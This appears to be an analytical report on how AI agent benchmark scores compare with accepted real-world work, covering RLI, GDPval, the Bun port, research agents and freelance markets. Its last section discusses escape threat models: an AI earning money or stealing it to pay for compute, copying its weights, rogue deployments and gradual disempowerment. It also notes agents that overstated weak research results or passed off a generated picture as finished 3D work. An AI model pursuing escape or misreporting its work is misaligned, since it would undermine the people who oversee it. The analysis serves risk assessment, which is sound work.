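Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the automatic grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The tests rarely rejected code that maintainers would have merged. METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 problems, and this had happened for only one problem.

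Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because the new code broke something else or failed to solve the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any solution that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as on the automatic tests, so the rejections weren't mainly over minor flaws.

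METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The reviewers also couldn't use the projects' normal automatic checks. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. Newer models may also do better.

If a maintainer would also reject half of GPT-5.2's successes on SWE-Lancer, its score would fall from 74.6% to about 37%, which is still 15 times its RLI score. This is only a rough guess, since SWE-Lancer uses different tests from SWE-bench.

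### How much of the gap is left

Automatic tests can therefore explain much of the difference between coding scores and accepted code. They explain none of the difference between GDPval and RLI, and task length explains little of it. The remaining explanations are the kind of work, the number of things that have to be right at once, and the agents' poor checking.

The kind of work is probably the most important of the three causes. The early successes were concentrated in a few types of project, and on APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8's score under the all-or-nothing rule was less than 40% below its partial-credit score. But the causes overlap too much to assign each a percentage of the failures. For example, a set of 3D files is hard for an agent to make and inspect, and has many parts that must match. Success rates by category and counts of the requirements each failed project missed would help separate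 the causes.

RLI also has no human pass rate comparable to METR's 68%, because it has only one human attempt per project. If other freelancers passed only 68% of the time, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about 23% of their rate, which would close only a little of the gap.

The effect of client feedback could be larger. Without any feedback, GPT-5.2 passed 23% of APEX-Agents tasks on a single attempt and 40% at least once in eight attempts. Researchers could give an agent the RLI evaluators' reasons for rejecting its work and let it try again. Until they do, it is unclear how many of the rejected projects an agent could make acceptable after a few comments.

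## How reliable are the scores and their rise over time?

RLI's best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The agents attempted the same 240 projects both times, but under very different conditions.

### Better models and better set-ups

The table compares the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 runs with the original runs described by Mazeika and colleagues and by Brand and Burnham.

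| | Original runs (2025) | July 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default in the desktop set-up | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Capped at $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed in advance | More than 30 professional programs |
| Scaffold | Scale AI's desktop software, the command-line agent OpenHands, or a finished product such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex CLI (Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents) with mouse and keyboard control added |
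| Review before submission | Left to the agent | A critic agent demands revisions |

The 2025 agents could probably have done better with more help. Those using OpenHands had separate AI tools for making images, speech and video, with a prompt that encouraged their use. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent using Google's Veo to make videos inherits Veo's weaknesses, such as inaccurate lettering. Its score then partly reflects Veo's abilities, not just those of the model the researchers meant to test.

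The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better tools and larger budgets as well as better models. Two comparisons suggest that the models mattered a lot. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that Claude Opus 4.5 already had more software and much more time than the launch agents, yet it completed only 3.75% of the projects. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same programs, but Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. Fable 5 had three times the spending cap, but its tokens also cost more, so the higher cap didn't allow three times as much work.

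Rerunning an old model in the new set-up would help separate the effect of the set-up from that of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% in 2025. If it scored 5% in the July set-up, the change in set-up would have multiplied its score by 2.4, and switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 would account for a further factor of 3.2. If it still scored 2.1%, the new set-up would not have raised its score.

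Even then, the new set-up might help only models good enough to use it. GPT-5, for example, did worse with a desktop than with only a command line. So researchers would also need to run Fable 5 in the old set-up, with an hour per project and no critic. If Fable 5 did badly there and Sonnet 4.5 did badly in the new one, most of the rise would come from combining a stronger model with the new set-up. The Center published neither test in July, though it says it plans to study the effect of spending more.

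This matters for forecasts, though not for knowing what the best agent can do today, because some of these improvements can happen only once. For example, raising the time limit to 24 hours helps a lot if an agent used to run out of time after an hour, but once the agent can finish in six hours, raising the limit further doesn't help.

GDPval's scores also depend on how the models were run. Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, but they ran Claude through its ordinary website so it could use a new file-creation feature. Brand and Burnham found no details of how Gemini or Grok were run. The original ranking therefore reflects differences between products as much as differences between models.

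A newer model can score lower than an older one because it takes fewer steps on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of GDPval-AA, which means Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons. But Astra took only 24 turns (steps in the agent's loop) per task, while Sol took 45 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took 60. Astra may have stopped before checking its files properly. A test that made it keep working would show whether it is worse at these tasks or just stops sooner.

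### How much could be luck?

Scale Labs notes under its leaderboard that the automation rate has no confidence interval. We can calculate one from the number of completed projects if we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
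| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The intervals for Manus and Fable 5 are far apart, so luck can't explain the rise between them. The order of the agents at launch, however, could easily be due to luck. The seven set-ups in the original study completed 27 projects in total, an average of just under four each. If all seven had been equally good, the luckiest would typically have completed six or seven, and Manus completed six. The Elo scores are better evidence that the launch agents differed.

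In July, Opus 4.8 completed five more projects than GPT-5.5, a difference that could also be due to chance. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence of a real difference. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time, even if they never completed the same project.

The speed of the rise is much less certain than its direction. Fable 5's score was 6.3 times Manus's, but Manus had only six successes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 15. Over eight months, that means a doubling time of between 2 and 5.5 months. Forecasts based on this trend should use the whole range, which still does not account for the change in set-up.

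GDPval has a different problem, because its verdicts aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% comes from 1,980 verdicts, which would give a margin of error of about two percentage points if they were independent. But they cover only 220 tasks, with nine verdicts each. If all nine verdicts on a task always agreed, the margin would be nearly seven points. The right figure is somewhere in between, so Claude may already have been level with the experts or clearly behind them.

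### Agreement between evaluators

Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, and call the evaluation process highly reliable. But agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails, since two evaluators who failed every project without examining the work would agree 100% of the time.

A fairer comparison is with evaluators who pass a few projects at random. If each of them passes a share q of the projects, and they vote independently, then

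chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 3%, this gives 0.0009 + 0.9409, or 94.2%, almost exactly the reported figure.

Still, the evaluators weren't voting at random. With q at 3%, at least two out of three random voters would pass a given deliverable about 0.26% of the time, which would mean four or five successes among the 1,680 deliverables in the launch results. There were 27, and the researchers had rechecked all of them. The evaluators could recognise some good work, but the 94.4% doesn't measure how well they could do so.

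A more useful figure would be how often a second evaluator agrees when the first passes a deliverable. Evaluators disagree in 5.6% of cases, so in about half of those, or 2.8% of all cases, the first passes the work and the second fails it. If individual evaluators passed 5% of deliverables, a second evaluator would confirm only 44% of those passes (2.2 of every 5). If they passed 4%, a second evaluator would confirm 30%. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often individual evaluators voted to pass, so the actual confirmation rate is unknown, but it could easily be below half. This is a good reason to use three votes and recheck the successes.

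The agreement rate among evaluators becomes more informative as agents improve. At Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3%, evaluators voting at random would agree only about half the time, so agreement of 94.4% would be excellent. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The Center for AI Safety didn't publish an agreement rate with its July results.

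GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, but this doesn't make them worse judges than RLI's evaluators. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

and the 71% is the average. An expert who calls a tie gets half credit for agreeing with one who picked a side. Flipping a coin would score 50% on this measure, so the experts did 21 points better than a coin. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

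### Mistaken verdicts

Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success on RLI but checked the failures less thoroughly. Two of them evaluated one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly preferred the human's version. From this, they conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of mistaken failures (false negatives) is at most 5.8%.

At that limit, evaluators would have been wrong about 5.8% of the 234 projects Manus failed. Manus would then have completed about 14 more projects, and its automation rate would have been over 8%. The true number of mistakes is probably much lower, since the co-authors found none in the 50 deliverables they checked. But a check of that size can't rule out an error several times larger than some of the scores.

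The sample also contained very little good work, since the success rate at launch was only 1.6%. So the check shows that evaluators were right to reject bad work, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they rejected good work. The researchers could measure this by having a second freelancer do some of the projects and mixing those deliverables in with the agents'.

Faults like the crude prongs on Fable 5's ring take longer to spot than an empty file, so mistaken passes are likely to become more common as agents improve, unless evaluators get more time. Brand and Burnham also say it is unclear what the benchmarks do to stop experts from judging the work only by how it looks. In its July post, the Center doesn't mention another audit of the successes, although checking Fable 5's 38 would still have been manageable.

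On GDPval, experts' grading mistakes now probably lower the best scores. If experts picked the wrong deliverable 10% of the time, a model that was truly better on every task would score only 90%, so GPT-5.5's 84.9% may be closer to the highest possible score than it seems. There is some evidence of such mistakes. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the reviewers' ratings favored GPT-5's work, though the reviewers could have been the ones who were wrong.

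### Automated judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge RLI work automatically. The judge opens the tested agent's deliverable and the freelancer's in real programs, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work.

The researchers calibrated the judge on four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold, which sets how good the work has to be, until the judge accepted about the same share. They then tested the judge on two newer models that hadn't been used in the calibration.

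| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Judge's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | none, by design |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center tried other reasonable thresholds and found a similar overestimate, so the researchers hadn't just picked an unlucky one.

Calibration failed because it only matched the number of passes, and a judge can accept the right number of projects while choosing the wrong ones. The older systems rarely produced work that looked good enough to fool the judge, so a suitable threshold could keep the total right despite the judge's mistakes, but the newer models produced much more of this work.

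With GPT-5.5's bathroom, for example, a judge that can't operate 3D software well sees the attractive picture made with an image generator, misses the malformed 3D model and accepts the project. The Center calls the picture "faked", which fairly describes the deliverable but isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 meant to deceive anyone.

The automated judge was better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the two are identical. The Center concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work an agent can do.

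Even for relative progress on RLI, the judge seems useful only for ranking systems, because it correctly rated Opus 4.8 above the older systems but greatly overestimated the improvement. According to the human evaluators, the pass rate rose about two and a half times, from 3.3% for the older systems to 8.33% for Opus 4.8. According to the judge, it rose about six times, from about 3% to 18.8%.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval looks much better in its reported results. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. GDPval's deliverables are also easier for an AI to inspect than RLI's, since most are ordinary office files.

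But the 66% is an average over several models. Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5 and found that it agreed less with experts when judging the work of capable OpenAI models. They connect this to earlier research in which AI models often favoured their own answers. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove that the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models, but using it to compare them with a competitor's would be risky.

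The same average could also hide the kind of error that the RLI judge made. A grader that consistently prefers one side could produce the same 66% as one that disagrees with experts at random, but the effect on a model's win rate would be very different, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many tasks.

The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code, and struggles with sounds other than speech. Because of limits like these, the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks.

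### Web access and old tasks

Both RLI and GDPval let agents browse the web, where an agent might find the answer instead of producing it. Some of the freelancers' finished work for RLI is online, so the researchers block the websites that host it. Brand and Burnham warn that archives and other sites may have copies despite the blocklists. They expect the overall effect to be small, since most projects are private and don't depend on specific information from the web. Mazeika and colleagues add that none of the project descriptions can be found through a search.

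A model might also have seen the tasks during training. Scale Labs acknowledges this risk for RLI's ten public projects. The risk is greater for GDPval, because OpenAI has published the prompts and input files for all 220 tasks behind the original scores. Those files could end up in a model's training data without the developer intending it.

GDPval's tasks are also getting old. More than half of them involve research, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks with web links that no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A model that attempts this task today can look up what happened, while the human expert had to make a forecast.

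Hindsight on old tasks could add at most about five points to a model's score, even if it turned a loss into a win on every one of them. The best GDPval score rose by 37 points between September 2025 and April 2026, so hindsight can't explain much of the increase. Dead links lower a new model's score, because they make a task harder for the model than it was for the expert.

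## What happens to AI work in real workplaces and markets?

Outside a benchmark, the person who accepts an agent's work usually bears the consequences if it is flawed, so real use is a better test of whether work is acceptable than an evaluator's verdict. But it is a worse test of autonomy, because people step in whenever they like and rarely record how long they spent.

### A large program ported in 11 days

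Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. The agents took 11 days, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

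Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. When he started it on all of them, the agents interfered with each other within about two minutes by running commands that could put aside or discard other agents' unfinished changes. He had Claude forbid those commands, and split the work across four separate copies of the code with 16 agents on each.

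For each file in Bun's Rust rewrite, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a round of fixes followed. The writing took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the code compiled at that point, and fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. The agents spent much of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass.

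Sumner accepted the work himself. Once every test passed on all six platforms, he checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands on his own computer and merged the code. He is not a neutral judge, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But other people now depend on the result, as Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun v1.4.0 inside it, when the latest public release of Bun was v1.3.14.

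Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which his team has fixed. One came from a line of Rust that looked almost the same as the Zig original, but Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version users receive. As a result, part of Bun's development server stopped working for some users, while it still worked in the developers' debugging version.

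Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing the procedure when something went wrong. He doesn't say how many hours this took, but even ten hours a day would add up to 110 hours, or about 2% of the three years of engineering time he thinks the job would have needed. So the agents did nearly all the work, but they might not have finished without him, because somebody had to notice that they were interfering with each other.

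The port also had advantages that few paid projects have. The agents could compare each new file with a working original, whereas an agent on RLI never sees the freelancer's version. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they worked on the new version because the team had written them in TypeScript, a third language. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, 1,100 times the $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 for an RLI project.

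### Research with no tests to pass

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research projects without a supervisor or an original paper to copy. They took the main questions from two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments and web access to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

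The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both papers also broke the conference's technical requirements, although the agents had explicit instructions about length.

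The agents used less than half of their model credits and finished with hours left, so neither time nor money was the obstacle. They had abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision and never received an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing them. RLI's early agents often didn't check their files, but these agents had been told about many of their mistakes, so a better reviewer alone would probably not have solved the problem.

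The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. They had also spent months on those questions, while the agents had spent six days. Conference reviewing is inconsistent even for human work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But the reviewers here were confident in their judgments, and their scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are too low to attribute to chance.

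The choice of model or scaffold doesn't seem to explain the result either. The main runs used Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. The researchers repeated one run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

These results fit the benchmark finding that agents are much better at writing code that passes tests than at finishing a project whose quality somebody has to judge. The Bun port fits too, since its quality was unusually easy to test. But the port also had a human supervisor and 55 times the model budget, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests. A useful next experiment would have a researcher read the agents' work once a day and tell them when to start again.

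### More code and less human review

Most AI-written code reaches a company in much smaller pieces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company with a "2x mandate", apparently a demand that its developers double their output. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests. The number of pull requests that undid an earlier change grew by a factor of only 1.4, and the share of such changes across the company fell slightly.

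The company nearly doubled its output without having to undo a larger share of it. But the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Later in the study, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review.

If those figures apply to the same period, we can estimate how many pull requests no human reviewed. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 180 afterwards, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 58, a fivefold increase. People reviewed more pull requests in total, about 122 instead of 89, but the share they reviewed fell from 89% to about 68%.

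The company's low rate of undone changes is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. Developers can undo a bad change only after someone notices it, and they may fix it with a further change instead. When METR asked maintainers to read AI code closely, they would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. The low rate could mean that the company's AI code was good, or that nobody looked closely enough to find its faults.

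The AI-written changes took more effort when people reviewed them. After the mandate, they received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge, but much of that time may have been waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent working on them.

A broader dataset suggests that human review is weakening elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% contained traces of AI use, and the real share must be higher because AI code doesn't always leave traces. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces.

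That gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, probably because a few very productive people submit large amounts of AI code with little review, while reviewers check most developers' AI code as often as their other code. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for all kinds of code, including code with no detectable AI. Some of that code may be AI-written too, but reviewers may also have less time for everything.

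Pull requests are an intermediate product in any case. A company could double its code changes without giving customers twice as many useful features.

### Upwork's test of human feedback

Upwork has tested agents on jobs from its own marketplace. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for, deliberately chosen to be simple and clearly described. Experienced freelancers turned each job post into a checklist of 5 to 20 criteria and marked the critical and important ones. An agent completed a job only if it met all of those. If it failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong, and the agent tried again.

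| Model | Completed alone | Completed after up to one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These jobs were clearly much easier than RLI's projects, but GPT-5 still failed four out of five of them. One round of feedback raised completion rates by 11 to 14 percentage points. Not every failed job got a second attempt, but the agents succeeded on 18% to 23% of those that did.

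Yi and colleagues report no second attempts without feedback, so some of the improvement could come from simply trying again, as it did for GPT-5.2 on APEX-Agents. According to the published procedure, the agents also received the checklist at the start, which a real client would not normally provide.

RLI left out content writing as too easy for AI, but on UpBench, GPT-5 completed only 14% of the writing jobs alone, while Claude completed 51%. Both did worse on administrative work, where Claude completed 21% of the jobs and GPT-5 completed 6%. The agents had few tools and no web access, which is a serious handicap for a job such as finding sales leads. A current model with a browser would probably do much better.

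Yi and colleagues also calculate when feedback is worth paying for. If a job is worth V to the client, the agent succeeds with probability s, and the attempt costs c, then

expected net value = s × V − c

Feedback is worth paying for when the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the job, exceeds the extra cost. Suppose a round of feedback adds an average of $10 per job in a freelancer's time. For Claude, feedback raises the chance of success by 11.4 points, so it pays on jobs worth more than about $88 (10 / 0.114). On cheaper jobs, the client would do better to risk a bad first attempt. On very valuable jobs, the client should hire a person from the start, because Claude still fails almost half the time after feedback.

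All these researchers work at Upwork, which makes money when clients hire people, so a finding that AI works best with human help suits the company. The finding is still plausible. The evidence on accepted work is weaker, because freelancers using a checklist decided whether to accept it in place of the clients.

### What has happened to freelance demand

Clients are posting fewer jobs in several fields where AI can help. Upwork postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation, according to counts by the data firm Vollna cited by Huxiu, a Chinese business news site. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork's managers said that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. Most RLI projects are in that price range.

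Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied whom clients hire by following 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to use each freelancer's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts that person would win in a quarter. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction.

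Finally, they compared the change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 across types of work. Relative to a category with no exposure to AI, signs of skill such as education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less important in the most exposed categories, and price became about 1.1% more important. The effects grew over time, reaching 10.1% and 1.8% in the final year, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

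Siddiq and Zhang think clients may increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable, because AI makes the quality of their work more similar. In support of this, freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage in the exposed categories, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

The sample includes only freelancers who won a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. It therefore excludes anyone who closed their account after losing all their work and anyone who joined later to sell AI-assisted services. The researchers also had no data on job postings or proposals, so they couldn't see which jobs clients had stopped advertising.

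Demand for other work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, finds that clients ask for AI skills in more kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from this message, but other Upwork data also show growth. Upwork (2026) reported in July that new contracts for generative AI and creative production had risen 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen 13%. These figures imply that total earnings in the category rose by about 65%.

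### Why demand and prices can't measure autonomy

A fall in freelance job postings doesn't show how much of the work AI did on its own. Suppose clients used to post 100 logo jobs a month and now post 70. Thirty clients may have given the job to an agent and got back a finished logo, which would be a high degree of autonomy. Or they may each have spent an evening trying prompts in an image generator, in which case the clients did much of the freelancers' work themselves.

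The second explanation is common. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) describes a September survey of US consumers. Among those who needed digital or creative work, 57.5% had used AI to do it themselves, and 19.1% had paid or hired someone. The summary doesn't report how long the people who used AI spent on the work or how good the results were.

Demand for translators can fall even when AI agents complete few translation jobs alone. Translation postings fell by 20% in 2025, but on UpBench, Claude completed just 17% of the translation jobs alone and GPT-5 completed 8%. These percentages are very rough because there were only 12 such jobs. A translator can still lose work to an agent if the client can fix the agent's translation or tolerate its flaws.

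Postings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Upwork has cut its 2026 revenue forecast because of AI automation and a weak labour market. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* adds that changes to Google's search are bringing Upwork fewer new clients. If a client who needs a logo never finds Upwork, the drop in postings looks the same as if AI had done the job.

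Prices are also a poor measure of agent autonomy, because freelancers use AI too. Huxiu reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, another marketplace, already use it. If AI cuts the time a designer needs for a logo from five hours to two, competition may push the price down even though no agent made the logo alone.

Average prices can rise as AI takes over work. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that client budgets for jobs open to automation rose by 5.71% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for those jobs fell, possibly because the cheapest ones disappeared first. If a market has five jobs at $100 and five at $500, the average is $300. If three of the $100 jobs disappear, the average rises to about $386, although no client is paying more for the same job.

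Freelance market data can also understate what agents can do, because clients may refuse to use an agent that could do the work. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cites Upwork data in which managers trusted people, with or without AI, more than AI alone, and the difference was growing. If managers still feel this way, demand for human freelancers could stay high even after agents can do the jobs well.

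Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' agents have been posting jobs on Upwork for tasks they can't complete, with little success so far. If they succeed, an agent could appear autonomous in filling a client's order while creating a new job for a freelancer.

### What a direct measure would record

A marketplace could measure autonomy by recording every job given to an agent, including failed and abandoned attempts. For each job, it would note whether the client accepted the result, how many revisions it took, how many minutes people spent on it, and whether the client later got a refund.

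Here is an invented example with two AI logo services:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted by clients | 60 | 60 |
| Average revisions per job | 1 | 3 |
| Total human minutes | 900 | 11,400 |
| Refunded later | 15 | 3 |
| Jobs accepted and not refunded | 45 | 57 |
| Human minutes per lasting success | 20 | 200 |

Both services would have 60 accepted logos in the initial sales data, even though Service A is far more autonomous. Service B is more reliable because people put in much more work. If a freelancer working alone would need 300 minutes to design a logo, Service A saves 93% of the human time per lasting success and Service B saves a third.

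The human minutes have to include the client's time, or a project could count as fully automated even if the client spent an evening rewriting prompts. They also have to include time spent on failed attempts, which would be left out if the service reported only its successes. Refunds matter because some faults appear only after the client has accepted the work, as Bun's 19 regressions did.

A platform already has records of which contracts clients paid for and which were refunded. The time people spent on the work would be the hardest data to collect, since a freelancer who charges for five hours has little reason to admit that an agent did four of them. A trial would probably have to pay freelancers to keep honest logs, regardless of what the logs showed.

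## What can these measures say about loss-of-control risk?

An AI system that had escaped human control couldn't count on anyone to help when it got stuck. For example, when the agents on the Bun port interfered with each other, Sumner had to change the procedure. Agents working without permission would have to notice and fix such a problem themselves, so how much work they can finish alone matters for safety.

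### Planning, tools and errors together

Whole projects test several abilities at once. In the RLI bathroom project, an agent has to read the plan, decide on an order of work, operate 3D software, notice when a wall is in the wrong place, and correct every file that the mistake affects. An agent would need similar persistence to keep itself running on a rented server, where it would have to install software, find out why a program crashed, and try something else.

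*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar reason for testing whole cyberattacks. Short hacking challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges but completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts. In cyber work, as in paid work, testing skills separately therefore seems to overstate what an agent can do alone.

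It is harder to say how far RLI results carry over to an escaped system. Many RLI failures involve how something looks or sounds, and an agent that makes crude prongs for a ring might still be good at repairing a server. Whole projects are a suitable test of what an escaped system could do, but most of RLI's projects don't involve the relevant kind of work.

### Paying for its own computing

An escaped system would also need computers to run on. METR's definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" lists what an agent would have to do by itself, including making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime". The agent would also have to turn the money into computing power and install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and scaffold on new machines. The AI Security Institute likewise counts acquiring money or computing power as one of four abilities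 an agent would need.

The institute's *RepliBench* tests those abilities with 86 tasks, which cover obtaining resources, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. According to *RepliBench*, the five models tested in 2025 posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that current models pose no such threat.

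Income matters only in combination with the other abilities. An agent that earns well as a freelancer but can't copy its weights elsewhere still depends on its developer, who can switch it off.

The agent could support itself with a low automation rate by taking only the jobs it does well. Suppose its computing costs $1,000 a month and each accepted logo leaves it $50 after the cost of failed attempts. Twenty logos a month would be enough, even if it failed at every other kind of work in RLI.

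Finding those twenty clients might be harder than drawing the logos. Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, and an agent would have to get past that verification or use somebody else's account. It would also have to keep its money, which the agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom failed to do when journalists talked it into giving away its inventory. Neither RLI nor SWE-Lancer tests these abilities.

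An escaped system might not need legitimate income, because it could steal money or take over computers without paying for them. An agent inside an AI company already runs on computers that the company pays for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. If such agents stayed on the company's computers, their freelance earnings would be irrelevant.

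### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US gross domestic product goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Workers spend the wages they earn, so companies have a reason to make what workers want.

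If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach people as wages, and their spending would have less influence on what the economy produces. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Competition would speed up these changes, because a company that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't.

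In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well, perhaps better than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

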